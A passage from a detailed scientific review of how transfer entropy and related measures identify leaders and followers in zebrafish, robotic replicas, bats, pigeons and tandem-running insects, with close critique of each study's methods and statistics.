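target turn rate = (1 + cos θ) × (k_v v sin φ + k_p d sin θ)

Here θ is the partner's direction as seen by the fish (zero is straight ahead), φ is the difference between their headings, v is the fish's speed and d is the distance between them. The alignment gain, k_v, sets how strongly the fish turns to match its partner's heading, and the attraction gain, k_p, sets how strongly it turns towards its partner. The factor (1 + cos θ) is 2 for a partner straight ahead and 0 for one directly behind. The leader is the fish with both gains set to zero, so it ignores its partner.

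To find realistic gains, Butail and colleagues fitted the model to 17 ten-minute recordings of live pairs. They excluded any stretch in which a fish was near the wall or far from its usual speed, which removed 67% of the data and left about 54 minutes.

They then gave the simulated followers the largest gains found in any of the 34 live fish, 31.9 for alignment and 5.72 for attraction, compared with averages of 12.56 and 1.29. The live fish with the strongest alignment showed no attraction, and the one with the strongest attraction had an alignment gain of only 13.7. The simulated leaders had an alignment gain of zero, which no live fish had. The simulated pairs were therefore more lopsided than any of the live pairs they were based on. They also had no walls around them, whereas in a tank a wall can make both fish turn at once.

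Butail and colleagues simulated 100 leader-follower pairs and 100 leaderless pairs, in which both fish had the large gains. Each simulation lasted 120 seconds. Sampling every 0.2 seconds gave 600 values of the sine of each fish's heading. The sine avoids the jump from 359° to 0°, but it is the same for headings of 30° and 150°.

The researchers compared net transfer entropy with the time lag found by lagged correlation and with event timing. Event timing measured which fish tended to make its sudden turns first, counting only turns within 20 milliseconds of each other. For each measure, they classified a pair as leader-follower if the absolute value exceeded a threshold, and used the sign to identify the leader. Accuracy was the share of all 200 pairs that they classified correctly.

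| Measure | Best accuracy | Threshold for best accuracy | Worst accuracy | Threshold for worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net transfer entropy | 87.5% | 0.17 bits | 53% | 0.01 bits |
| Time lag | 72.5% | 0.08 s | 53% | 0.01 s |
| Event timing | 53.5% | 0.011 | 51% | 0.02 |

Calling every pair leaderless would have scored 50%, so event timing was almost useless. But it was unlikely to work in this model, because sudden turns are random and independent, and a simulated fish takes about 0.6 seconds to adjust its turn rate to its partner, so it cannot copy a sudden turn within 20 milliseconds. Event timing might work better with real fish that startle together.

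### How much depends on the threshold

The 87.5% accuracy is the best result from many settings. Butail and colleagues tried bin widths from 0.03 to 0.40 and kept 0.1, which best separated the two groups. They then tried a range of thresholds, and they measured accuracy on the same 200 pairs they had used to choose both settings. Because they tuned only two settings, accuracy on new pairs from the same simulation would probably be only a little lower.

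Applying the threshold to real fish is a bigger problem. Net transfer entropy depends on the recording and the analysis settings as well as the strength of the follower's response, so 0.17 bits is not a general standard. A follower with average gains would tend to produce a smaller value than these simulated followers, and the pair might well be classed as leaderless. Researchers studying live fish have no pairs with known leaders to use in choosing a better threshold.

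Almost any pair exceeds a threshold as low as 0.01 bits, so at that threshold the method must have misclassified nearly all the leaderless pairs. It still classified 53% of pairs correctly, or 106 out of 200, so it must have identified the right leader in most of the 100 leader-follower pairs. The sign was therefore usually right when there was a strong leader, and the harder task was to tell whether there was a leader at all. An analyst who looks only at the sign will find a leader in every pair, including pairs that have none.

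Net transfer entropy is also a rough guide to how strongly a follower responds. In a second set of simulations, Butail and colleagues gave the follower 50 different combinations of gains, from zero to the large values. Net transfer entropy correlated with the alignment gain (r = 0.561), but its correlation with the attraction gain was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.251, p = 0.079). They attribute the difference to their use of headings, which alignment changes directly. The measure could therefore miss a follower that stays close to its leader without matching its heading.

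Butail and colleagues consider the correlation with alignment strong enough to compare the strength of influence between pairs, but this seems optimistic because a correlation of 0.561 means that the alignment gain accounts for only about 31% of the variation. *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model* (2025) simulated an influencer and a follower as particles that adjust their headings to each other. Transfer entropy was larger in a phase where the headings took a wider range of values, so one pair of fish may have higher transfer entropy than another partly because it turns more.

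### A replica on a preset path

Butail, Ladu and colleagues (2014), in *Information Flow in Animal-Robot Interactions*, put a live zebrafish in the central compartment of a tank. Behind a transparent partition, a robotic arm moved a painted 3 cm plastic replica in a figure of eight at about 5.7 cm per second, wagging it three times a second to imitate a beating tail. In the control condition, a second live fish took the replica's place. Each trial used a new fish, which had ten minutes to get used to the tank before five minutes of filming. The researchers discarded trials with abnormal behaviour, such as long periods of freezing, which left ten trials with the replica and nine with a live partner.

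They calculated transfer entropy from positions across the width of the tank, divided into seven bins and sampled every two seconds. On average, it was significantly higher from the replica to the fish than from the fish to the replica (p = 0.007). Between two live fish, it did not differ significantly by direction (p = 0.193). *Inferring Causal Relationships in Zebrafish-Robot Interactions through Transfer Entropy* (Porfiri, 2018), a review of this and later experiments, gives the values for one trial of each type.

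| Trial | From the replica or partner to the fish (bits) | From the fish to the replica or partner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | 0.638 | 0.357 |
| Live partner | 0.524 | 0.615 |

In the replica experiment, transfer entropy showed the correct direction of influence, but the 0.357 bits from the fish to the replica should have been zero. Butail, Ladu and colleagues call this flow "misleading, but not unexpected", and suggest that some relation between the two movements is likely in such a small space.

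Part of the error probably comes from using too short a target history. When the replica is in the middle of the tank, the position of a fish trailing behind it shows which way the replica is moving, which the replica's own position doesn't. Porfiri notes that a longer history should reduce the false value, because the replica's path repeats.

The small amount of data is another likely cause. Five minutes sampled every two seconds gives 150 samples, whereas seven bins give 343 combinations of states. Porfiri argues that fewer combinations can actually occur, since a fish cannot jump between distant bins in a single step. But even if each fish can only stay in its bin or move to a neighboring one, 133 combinations remain, about one per sample. He accepts that the recordings could be considered too short.

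Transfer entropy can also differ between the two directions when the fish isn't responding to the replica. The replica's regular path is easier to predict than the fish's, so its partner's position adds less to the prediction. To rule this out, the researchers generated ten artificial replica paths with the same rhythm but a random delay, and paired them with the real fish. Transfer entropy from these paths to the fish averaged 0.25 bits, even though the fish could not have responded to them. This was significantly less than from the real replica (p < 0.001). Because the real and artificial paths had the same rhythm, rhythm can't explain the difference, and the fish were probably responding to the replica.

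The result also depended on the sampling interval. For one trial, Butail, Ladu and colleagues recalculated the net transfer entropy with intervals from 0.06 to 5 seconds. Intervals above half a second mostly gave the replica as the leader, which was correct, but shorter intervals gave the fish. They suspect that correlated tracking noise caused the reversal. With two live fish, the researchers would not have known that the shorter intervals gave the wrong leader.

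Porfiri's review also covers experiments in which zebrafish received caffeine and watched a small shoal of replicas. The fish could not affect the replicas at any dose, yet the difference in transfer entropy between the two directions was significant in only two of the four dose groups. Either transfer entropy missed some responses or the fish in the other groups hardly responded. The experiment can't show which, because the experimenters did not set how strongly the replicas influenced the fish.

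### Making the replica follow the fish

A stronger test is to reverse the roles and see whether the result reverses too. Kim, Ruberto and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus*, used cameras to track a live fish and sent its position to a robotic arm twice a second. The arm could make a replica copy the fish across the width of the tank, in depth, towards and away from the partition, or in all three dimensions. The replica followed a path recorded earlier from another live fish in any dimension where it was not copying, which avoided the repetitive figure of eight.

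Each condition had ten trials. The table gives the leader indicated by net transfer entropy, which Kim and colleagues calculated separately for movement across the tank and for movement in depth.

| What the replica copied | Leader across the tank | Leader in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replica (p = 0.012) | Replica (p = 0.010) |
| Movement towards and away from the partition | Replica (p = 0.046) | Not significant (p = 0.070) |
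| Movement across the tank | Fish (p < 0.0001) | Replica (p = 0.0008) |
| Movement in depth | Replica (p = 0.006) | Fish (p = 0.001) |
| Movement in all three dimensions | Fish (p < 0.0001) | Fish (p = 0.004) |
| Nothing (two live fish, no replica) | Fish in the side compartment (p = 0.024) | Fish in the side compartment (p = 0.033) |

In the tests with the replica, nine of the ten results were significant and correct, and the tenth was in the correct direction but not significant. When the replica copied the fish in only one dimension, the fish led in that dimension and the replica led in the other. A single overhead camera would have recorded only one of these two relationships.

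When both fish were live, neither had a preset path, yet the fish in the narrow side compartment appeared to lead in both dimensions, almost as clearly as a replica that copied none of the live fish's movements. It may have led. But Kim and colleagues had kept the robotic arm moving a bare rod in that fish's compartment to match the sights and sounds of the other trials. If both fish reacted to the rod and the nearer one reacted first, it would seem to lead.

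The evidence from the preset replica is weaker than the evidence from the copying one. Kim and colleagues tested whether the average net value differed from zero, which assumes that bias is equal in both directions. But the replica was consistently slower than the live fish and so probably easier to predict, which alone could make it appear to lead. Swapping partners between trials would have shown how much of the effect came from this bias. Slowness cannot explain the reversals when the replica copied the fish, because the replica was slow then too.

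### Reacting and following

These experiments test whether transfer entropy finds the direction of influence, not whether the fish followed the replica in the ordinary sense of going where it went. Butail and colleagues wrote in 2016 that live fish in earlier experiments had probably not perceived the replicas as leaders.

In an experiment described in Porfiri's review, zebrafish swam in a ring-shaped channel around a replica of a red tiger oscar, a predatory fish. Net transfer entropy correctly showed that the replica influenced the zebrafish, but other measures of their behaviour indicated that they were avoiding it. If a leader is defined as the individual with more influence, the replica counts as the leader even though the zebrafish did not follow it. With a live predator, net transfer entropy was not significant in either direction, which Porfiri attributes to each animal watching the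 other.

Fish may also react to the equipment. In another experiment that Porfiri reviews, a transparent model moved through the water in place of the painted replica. Transfer entropy from the model to the fish was still higher than in the control, perhaps because the fish noticed the moving water or heard the model hit the partitions. Kim and colleagues' zebrafish responded to the replica but spent much less time near it than near a live fish, and the researchers concluded that the fish did not take it for another zebrafish in any condition. In The Transmitter's *Robots marry natural neuroscience experimental control to probe animal interactions*, the neuroscientist Steve Chang raises the same doubt about robots in general, saying that an animal may treat one as a social partner or as "some really special case of some nonsocial object".

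A stricter test requires the robot to lead the fish to a set place. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026), a robotic fish had 15 minutes to lead a live one back and forth between goals in opposite corners of a tank. A frightened fish might react to every move the robot made without reaching a goal. Researchers could calculate transfer entropy for such trials to see whether high values coincide with successful leading or only with agitation.

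### Virtual fish

Projected images avoid the rods, the splashing and most of the mechanical limits of a replica. In *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish*, Escobedo, Reynaud and colleagues (2026) placed a rummy-nose tetra, a small schooling fish, in a hemispherical bowl and projected a virtual companion onto the bowl's inner surface. The companion moved by rules the researchers had derived from pairs of real fish. In one condition, it responded to the real fish. In another, it kept the same basic movement settings but ignored the real fish, which made it a known leader.

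The real fish stayed much closer to the companion that ignored it than a simulation without social responses predicted, and closer still to the one that responded. This is better evidence of following than a reaction alone would be. The companion's lifelike appearance and movement probably mattered, since Escobedo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with similar equipment in which fish did not follow a plain moving sphere well.

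Couture (2026), in *Telling coordination from coincidence*, reanalysed these recordings with a measure called the interaction share. It compares two forecasts of the pair's combined velocity half a second ahead, one based on the pair's own history and the other on the assumption that each fish moves independently. The share is the proportion of the second forecast's squared error that the first removes. It was 0.063 when the virtual fish responded and 0.019 when it did not. If the forecast errors are Gaussian, these figures correspond to about 0.047 and 0.014 bits per forecast.

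Couture also tested recordings in which the fish were known to interact very little or not at all. Pairs of zebrafish had an interaction share of 0.023 in the light, but about zero under infrared light, in which they cannot see. Artificial pairs made from fish filmed alone also scored about zero. The interaction share therefore seems good at detecting whether fish interact, which was the harder problem for net transfer entropy in the 2016 simulations. But it can't identify the leader, because it stays nearly the same when the recording runs backwards. A low share also doesn't mean that influence runs only one way, because a slower virtual fish that responded to the real one scored lower than the virtual fish that ignored it.

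Virtual fish could also serve as known followers. The Max Planck Society's *In VR school, fish teach robots* describes a test in which a real fish swam with a virtual one that was controlled alternately by a real fish's movements and by a following algorithm. The real fish behaved the same way in both cases. Researchers could use such a follower to make the real fish the known leader, then check whether transfer entropy identifies it.

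A method that works when influence runs only one way may still fail when two animals respond to each other. Pairs of real zebrafish alternate their bursts of swimming. In simulations described in the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Finding the beat of collective animal motion*, this alternation appeared only when both fish adjusted their timing to each other, not when one kept a fixed beat. A preset replica doesn't adjust its timing to the live fish, so the two may swim in a different rhythm from the live pairs researchers want to understand.

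*Behavioral Teleporting of Individual Ethograms onto Inanimate Robots* offers a way to study mutual influence while controlling it. Two live zebrafish swam in separate tanks and interacted through robotic replicas. The study used transfer entropy, compared with 20,000 randomly generated values, to detect their influence on each other. An experimenter could use this set-up to create live pairs with any chosen balance of influence, by weakening or cutting the link in one direction and leaving the other intact.

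## Flying bats: the same recordings, two different leaders

Nicole Abaid's group at Virginia Tech analysed the same ten short films of bats flying in pairs twice and got different results. In 2015 the results leaned towards the bat in front as the leader, and in 2019 they pointed to the bat behind. Researchers can't turn off one wild bat's influence on another, so a claim about which bat leads depends on how they analyse the recordings.

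### The bat in front

Orange and Abaid (2015), in *A transfer entropy analysis of leader-follower interactions in flying bats*, filmed wild bats with six infrared cameras at 60 frames a second in a corridor-like part of a cave in Jinan, China. They selected ten pairs that had the corridor to themselves and labeled the bat that entered first as the front bat. Eight pairs flew straight through and two turned back. The bats in a pair were about 3 m apart on average, and the rear bat seemed to repeat the front bat's turns a little later.

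Orange and Abaid described steering by its curvature, which is the bat's sideways acceleration divided by the square of its speed. A curvature of 0.5 per metre means that the bat is flying along an arc with a radius of 2 m. The number has no sign, so a left turn looks the same as an equally sharp right turn, and the analysis cannot distinguish a bat that copies its partner from one that veers away. They sorted the curvatures into ten bins. They sampled 40 times a second because bats of this size beat their wings about ten times a second and can call four times per beat.

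Orange and Abaid expected the rear bat to turn when it reached the place where the front bat had turned. For each pair, they divided the distance between the bats by the rear bat's speed, which gave delays of 0.44 to 0.92 seconds, and compared the rear bat's curvature with the front bat's curvature that much earlier. Fixing the delay is more cautious than searching for the one that gives the highest transfer entropy. But they used this delay only when measuring influence from front to rear, because the rear bat has not yet been where the front bat is. From rear to front, they used a delay of one step, or 25 milliseconds. They concede that this difference may seem unfair but consider it inherent in flying one behind the other. It is inherent in retracing a path, but not in other kinds of influence. If a front bat took a tenth of a second to react to the bat behind it, this analysis could easily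 miss the reaction.

Average transfer entropy was highest from the front bat to the rear bat with the longer delay, but not significantly higher than from rear to front (p = 0.30) or between bats from different pairs (p = 0.44). When both directions had a delay of one step, their transfer entropy was almost indistinguishable (p = 0.99), so the trend in favour of the front bat came entirely from the longer delay.

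The cave could have produced that trend, much as a winding path made the front particle seem to lead in Perna and colleagues' simulation. The delay lines up the two bats at the same place, so a rock that both must fly around would bend both aligned paths at the same point. Orange and Abaid's control matched bats from different pairs using random delays, so it did not line them up at the same place and could not remove that effect.

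The delay also increases the amount of usable data, because the front bat comes into view first and the rear bat's flight can be paired with the front bat's earlier flight. Orange and Abaid required each pair to share the view for at least 50 frames, which is 33 samples at 40 per second. A delay of half a second can add up to 20 more. With so few samples, extra data can raise a binned estimate. For two unrelated animals that are equally likely to be in any of ten bins at each step, the average estimate is about 1.4 bits with 33 samples and 1.6 bits with 53, although the true value is zero. The average starts to fall only beyond roughly a hundred samples. Bats do not use the bins evenly, so these figures would not apply to them exactly, but the delayed value could be the highest for this reason alone.

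Orange and Abaid acknowledge that their recordings may be too short for a reliable result. They also calculated that 12 pairs instead of 10 would have given them a 95% chance of a significant result. This is hard to believe, because with p-values of 0.30 and above they would probably have needed several times as many pairs.

### The bat behind

Roy and colleagues reanalysed the ten pairs in 2019. They joined the front bats' curvatures into one long series and the rear bats' into another, rather than analysing each pair separately. They also replaced the bins with the KSG estimator, set to eight neighbours, and dropped the long delay.

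| Choice | Orange and Abaid | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Each pair separately | Ten pairs joined together |
| Estimator | Ten bins | KSG, eight neighbours |
| Samples per second | 40 | 180 |
| Delay, front to rear | 25 ms, or 0.44 to 0.92 s | 5.6 ms |
| Delay, rear to front | 25 ms | 5.6 ms |
| Control | 1,000 mismatched pairs with random delays | 100 datasets with swapped partners |
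| Result | Trend from front to rear, not significant | Significant from rear to front only |

The 2019 control was better suited to ruling out the cave's shape as an explanation, because swapped partners flew through the same space in the same order. Joining the pairs also gave the estimator more data than any single pair had, but it gave the longest flights the most weight. The two pairs that turned back supplied 2.5 of the 7.3 seconds of shared flight, over a third. Swapping partners usually matched a bat that turned back with one that flew straight on. If something in the cave made both bats of a pair turn back, their shared turn would be missing from most of the control data and would look like interaction.

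Roy and colleagues compared the transfer entropy in each direction with its own control, but did not test the difference between the two directions. The two values may hardly differ even if one is slightly above its threshold and the other slightly below. The result also depended on how many neighbours the estimator used. They tried 2 to 15, and transfer entropy from rear to front was significant only with more than five.

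### Could a bat respond within one step?

The joined series had 1,317 points. At 180 points a second, that is 7.3 seconds of flight, or about 73 wingbeats. The cameras recorded 60 frames a second, so only about 440 of the points could correspond to actual frames, and the rest were interpolated. Neither paper checks whether a bat could react within one 5.6-millisecond step, but this can be checked with figures from the 2015 paper.

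A bat almost certainly could not detect its partner's turn and respond within one step of 5.6 milliseconds. Sound travels about 1.9 m in that time, and the average distance between the bats was greater than that in nine of the ten pairs, so a call from the rear bat would usually take more than one step to reach the front bat. At four calls per wingbeat, the calls come 25 milliseconds apart, or more than four steps. A front bat that saw its partner would not have to wait for the sound, but it would still have to change its wing stroke, and a full beat takes 18 steps.

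This does not rule out influence from the rear bat. A turn lasts much longer than 5.6 milliseconds, so the rear bat's present curvature also reflects its earlier movement, and a slow response by the front bat could affect the transfer entropy at a one-step delay. But a one-step delay is a poor way to compare the strength of two slow responses.

Interpolation makes the order of events even less certain. The curve between two frames depends on the frames after it as well as those before it, so an interpolated point already contains some information about where the bat will go next. The KSG estimator may also have treated nearly identical points as independent evidence. The eight moments most similar to a given one could be the four just before it and the four just after, all within 22 milliseconds and based on the same few frames. Analysts can exclude neighbours this close in time, but the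 paper mentions no such exclusion.

The 2019 analysis was also poorly placed to find a rear bat following half a second behind. It used only the time when both bats were in view, which was between 0.35 and 1.32 seconds per pair. In five of the ten pairs, this was shorter than the delay that Orange and Abaid had calculated. The part of the front bat's flight that the rear bat would have been retracing was therefore missing from the data. (The two analyses do not seem to have used exactly the same stretches of film either, since seven of these shared flights fall short of the 50 frames that the 2015 paper required.)

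The two analyses therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The 2015 analysis tested whether the rear bat turned where the front bat had turned about half a second earlier, while the 2019 analysis tested whether the curvature of one bat's path helped predict the curvature of the other's almost immediately afterward. Both kinds of influence could exist in the same pair, with the rear bat following the front bat's path and the front bat adjusting to the rear bat's calls.

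### The case for a leader at the back

Roy and colleagues argue that their result makes sense for bats, though they admit it may seem counterintuitive. A bat navigates by echolocation, sending calls forwards and listening to the echoes, so the bat in front can hear the one behind. They also cite an earlier study of meerkats that found influence from rear to front.

Bats may also use senses other than hearing to follow a leader. *Perceptual Modalities Guiding Bat Flight in a Native Habitat* examined leader-follower pairs of another species, *Myotis velifer*, chosen from 277 pairs of flight paths. It used a method similar to lagged correlation to measure how long a follower took to match its leader's new direction. According to Roy and colleagues, the delays were too short for communication by echolocation, which suggests another cue, such as vision. The bats in those pairs entered the cameras'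 view less than 1 m apart. All ten pairs in the Chinese cave were further apart than that on average, so they may not have had the same cues.

Their second argument is that a different method, convergent cross mapping, gave the same answer. It reverses the usual logic of prediction. If the rear bat influences the front bat, the front bat's movements should contain traces of what the rear bat did. An analyst can then use the front bat's movements to estimate the rear bat's, as follows:

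1. Describe the front bat at one moment by a short run of its recent curvatures.
2. Find other moments when the front bat had a similar run.
3. Look up the rear bat's curvature at those moments, and use a weighted average as an estimate of its curvature now.
4. Repeat for every moment, and correlate the estimates with the rear bat's actual curvatures.

A high correlation is evidence that the rear bat influences the front bat. If the influence is real, the correlation should rise and then level off as more data go into the calculation, which is why the method is called convergent.

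For the ten pairs, the correlation was about 0.75 when the front bat's movements were used to estimate the rear bat's, compared with 0.35 the other way round. Both were significantly higher than with swapped partners, and Roy and colleagues took the larger one to mean that influence ran mainly from rear to front. But the larger correlation was still rising when all the data had been used, and the method requires it to level off.

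The agreement between the two methods is also weaker support than it seems, because both used the same 1,317 points. Errors from tracking, interpolation or the mixture of flights would have affected both. Convergent cross mapping also assumes that the data come from a single system whose parts affect one another, but the joined series came from ten separate pairs.

Transfer entropy calculated from the bats' three-dimensional velocities again showed significant influence only from rear to front. This suggests that the result does not depend on using curvature. However, the velocities came from the same interpolated paths, and there was much less data than a three-dimensional analysis ideally needs.

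Roy and colleagues also analysed 20 pairs filmed in 2015 with strips of thin plastic film hung in the bats' way. Fourteen pairs flew through the strips and six turned back. With curvature, transfer entropy was significant in both directions in both groups, and convergent cross mapping identified no leader. With velocity, transfer entropy was again significant in both directions for the pairs that flew through, but in neither direction for those that turned back. About half the data on turning back came from a single pair, so those results show little about bats in general.

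The obstacles may not explain the change from one-way to mutual influence, because the researchers also changed their equipment between the two years, from cameras running at 60 frames a second to thermal cameras running at 25. The tracks had 180 points a second, so about six in every seven points for the obstacle flights were interpolated. Filming flights with and without obstacles in the same season with the same cameras would have separated the effect of the obstacles from that of the equipment.

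No one has checked the 2015 trend or the 2019 result against pairs with a known leader. Roy and colleagues tested both of their methods on a pair of simple equations with a known direction of influence, and both identified it correctly. But unlike the bat recordings, those equations produced long, clean series with an effect at the very next step. The researchers recommend testing the methods on simulated moving animals. A useful simulation would make the rear bat retrace the front bat's path half a second later, record both at 60 frames a second, and keep only ten short stretches. If the 2019 method then identified the rear bat as the leader, its result for the real bats would be very weak evidence of which one led.

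### Gray bats and their calls

Recording calls should help to show whether front bats respond to calls from behind. Shaffer and Abaid (2020), in *Transfer Entropy Analysis of Interactions between Bats Using Position and Echolocation Data*, used four thermal cameras and eight microphones to record gray bats leaving a colony of about 10,000 in a culvert in Bristol, Virginia. They assigned each call to the front or rear bat by its loudness and frequency pattern. They analysed 20 pairs, ten from the first ten minutes of the evening flight and ten from about 45 minutes later, when most of the colony had left.

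In the early group, transfer entropy for turning was significant from rear to front but not front to rear. Adding the calls strengthened the rear-to-front result. Shaffer and Abaid suggest that the front bat listens to the rear bat's calls and adjusts its turning. They found no significant influence on turning in the late group or in all 20 pairs together. They propose that the early bats may have been hungrier or that more of the early pairs combined an adult with a juvenile, but they had no data on hunger or age.

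The standard for significance was low. Shaffer and Abaid counted a value as significant if it was more than one standard deviation above the average for 250 random pairings. If the random values follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them would pass. Without the calls, there were six comparisons for turning, two directions in each of three sets of pairs, so we would expect about one significant result by chance alone, and the study found one.

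The results for speed are harder to attribute to chance because five of the six comparisons passed. But influence appeared in both directions in the early group and in all the pairs combined. In the late group it appeared only from rear to front, but Shaffer and Abaid thought the difference was too small to be good evidence of a leader. Adding the calls generally did not strengthen these results.

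Shaffer and Abaid regard their findings as consistent with the 2019 findings. They used new bats of a different species, which is a better test than reanalyzing the ten original pairs. But the method was largely the same. They joined the data from the pairs, interpolated film shot at 30 frames a second to 120 points a second, and looked one step (8.3 milliseconds) ahead. A flaw in this procedure could produce the same false leader in both studies.

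### Avoiding each other and swapping roles

Like the zebrafish that avoided a replica predator, bats can influence each other without following. In *Gray bats heighten their response to social cues when navigating group flight* (2026), researchers filmed wild gray bats on their usual foraging route after adding unfamiliar obstacles. The bats tended to stay close to a wall but spaced themselves out when flying in groups. In a simulation based on the recordings, the bats avoided one another more strongly near the obstacles. This fits the two-way influence that Roy and colleagues found between bats flying among obstacles, if that influence was avoidance rather than leadership. An unsigned measure such as curvature would not distinguish the two.

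Bats may also take turns at leading. In a 2015 study, pairs hunting over water swapped the roles of leader and follower, and each copied the direction the other had been flying up to half a second earlier. That delay is close to those in Orange and Abaid's analysis and about 90 times the step Roy and colleagues used. Marc Holderied, a biologist at the University of Bristol and one of the researchers, told National Geographic (2015) that one bat sometimes sped up while the other slowed down to avoid a collision. In such a manoeuvre, each bat's speed helps predict the other's, regardless of which one is choosing the route.

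Pradhan (2025) published more detailed data on these exchanges for *Sensorimotor strategies for rapid leadership takeover in flying echolocating bats*. The dataset covers the calls of bats flying alone, leading and following. It also gives the speed and turning rate of leading and following bats in flights with and without a change of leader, and the relative times at which they began to turn. Those times could show whether the bat that takes over the lead also turns first.

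## Pigeons, meerkats, ants and termites: does the measured leader know the way?

Nobody knew which of the Chinese bats, if either, was choosing the route. For some other animals, researchers have independent evidence of which one knows the way, and they can compare that animal with the measured leader. They can train one pigeon on a route that another doesn't know, and an ant that guides a nestmate to a new nest has already been there. This check is weaker than one using a replica fish on a preset path, because training a pigeon ensures that it knows the route but not that other pigeons will follow it.

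### Pigeon flocks ranked by delay

The earlier method, lagged correlation, produced clear rankings. *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks* used GPS loggers to track 13 homing pigeons in flocks of up to ten, around the loft and on flights home from about 15 km away. About 63% of pairs had a clear leader and follower. In 12 of the 15 flights, the ranking contained no loops, such as A leading B, B leading C and C leading A. Higher-ranked birds flew nearer the front (r = 0.86).

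It is much less clear whether they were better navigators. The researchers released each ranked bird once to fly home alone. Higher-ranked birds tended to take straighter routes, but the correlation just missed significance (p = 0.074), even after the researchers left out one bird that had taken a very long way home. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) also questions how much of a flock's behaviour a strict hierarchy can explain, since the most common delay between two pigeons was zero. A zero delay could mean that the birds respond to each other or that both respond to something else.

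Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, varied which birds knew a release site to test whether that knowledge affected leadership. They trained half of each flock at one site and half at another, each about 10 km from home. Eight training flights shortened the birds' routes by 71% on average. Two flocks of nine or ten then flew home eight times from each site, so every bird was experienced at one site and new to the other. If knowledge determined rank, the half trained at each site should have ranked higher on flights from that site.

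Experience had no significant effect on the pigeons' rank overall (p = 0.110). It seemed to matter only for the top rank, which an experienced bird held in 23 of the 32 flights (p = 0.020). The statistical significance of that result depends on one pigeon, which accounted for all six of the flights led by an experienced bird in one series of eight. Without that series, the share is almost the same, 17 of 24, but the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The first two flights of each series, when the untrained birds knew least, are more persuasive because an experienced bird always ranked highest in them.

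Extra training may do little to change which birds lead if they already know some of the route. In *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons*, Flack, Akos and colleagues (2013) gave selected birds extra solo training, and the hierarchy stayed the same. But all the birds had already made eight flights together, and Watts and colleagues note that they had probably learned the route about as well as they ever would.

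Speed may explain more of the ranking than knowledge does. Pettit, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons*, simulated pairs of birds and found that a difference in speed was enough to make the faster bird lead, because it ends up in front and the bird in front tends to turn first. In their real pairs, the leader also tended to be the bird that flew faster alone. But speed and knowledge are hard to separate, because a pigeon that is sure of its route may fly faster. Freeman, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Group decisions and individual differences*, found that the birds most faithful to their own route when alone were more likely to lead in a pair, which suggests that certainty also plays a part.

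A high rank may also mean less in a large flock. *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* fitted a model to flights by flocks of two, four and eight pigeons and found that influence was spread more evenly in the larger flocks.

### An experienced pigeon and a naive one

Valentini, Pavlic and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons*, applied transfer entropy to pairs in which only one bird knew a route home. The flights came from an earlier experiment in which a pigeon flew home alone 12 times, then 12 times with a naive partner. The researchers then removed the older bird and gave the younger one, now experienced, a new naive partner. They repeated this to form chains of five generations. The first generation flew solo and the other four flew in pairs, so ten chains produced 40 pairs. The analysis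 used 343 flights, excluding those in which the birds were more than 250 m apart on average.

Pigeons in the chains eventually flew more direct routes than pigeons that always flew alone or with the same partner. The straight-line distance home was 92% of the distance they flew, compared with 83% for solo birds and 85% for fixed pairs. New birds therefore seemed to help improve the route, although they had never flown it before.

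Valentini and colleagues coded each bird as turning clockwise or anticlockwise five times a second, and took into account ten past turns of the bird being predicted. On average, knowing the naive bird's turns reduced the uncertainty about the experienced bird's next turn by 18.7% to 21.4%, while knowing the experienced bird's turns reduced the uncertainty about the naive bird's next turn by 17.7% to 20.5%. The naive bird was the better predictor in the first two generations of pairs, the two were about even in the next, and the experienced bird was the better predictor in the last. Valentini and colleagues suggest that a newcomer has less to add once the route is good.

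The figure of about 20% is probably too high. The researchers estimated the probabilities separately for each flight. A typical flight lasted under nine minutes and gave about 2,600 samples, but there are 4,096 possible combinations of ten past turns, the partner's turn and the next turn. For two unrelated birds that used every combination of past turns equally often, the chi-squared formula gives an average transfer entropy of about 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. The formula is rough with so little data, and real pigeons keep turning the same way for several samples, so the actual bias should be smaller. But the researchers also chose the sampling interval and history length that gave the highest total transfer entropy, which favours settings with a large bias.

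Pairs of birds that had flown together scored significantly higher than pairs that had not. This is good evidence of a connection between partners, though a shared gust of wind could also produce one. It is weaker evidence about which partner had more influence, because the scores for the two directions of influence differed by only about one percentage point.

Position gave a clearer result than experience. Whenever the birds were within 30 m of each other, the one in front was the better predictor. Valentini and colleagues therefore used position to judge which bird was leading at any moment, including when a pair departed more than 300 m from its previous route. On a new pair's first flight, the naive bird started 31 of 44 such departures. From the second flight on, both birds were about equally likely to start one.

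The experienced bird went along, at least at first, with a partner that did not know the way. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* compared seven models of how the routes improve and found that simple averaging of the birds' preferences was enough. If pairs do this, a naive bird would shift the route just by preferring a different direction, and the experienced bird would not need to judge whether that direction was good.

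Earlier studies of pigeon pairs had found that the experienced bird usually led. They identified the leader as the bird whose habitual route was closer to the pair's path. The transfer entropy analysis here instead compared turns a fifth of a second apart, and transfer entropy fell towards zero as the interval approached four seconds. The two findings are compatible, because a naive bird that flies unsteadily could cause many small corrections in its partner while the pair keeps to the partner's route.

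### Tandem runs in ants and termites

In a tandem run, one insect follows close behind another, tapping it with its antennae. The insect in front is plainly the guide, so an analysis of turning should identify it as the leader. *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors* examined 20 runs by the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, 17 by the termite *Coptotermes formosanus* and 20 by the termite *Reticulitermes speratus*, using 15 minutes of each.

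The leading ant knows the way because it has already found the new nest where it is taking its nestmate. The leading termite, a female followed by a male, has no destination yet. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* explains that the pair is still looking for a nest site and only has to stay together.

The researchers analysed turning (clockwise or anticlockwise) and pausing separately, counting the shortest 10% of steps as pauses.

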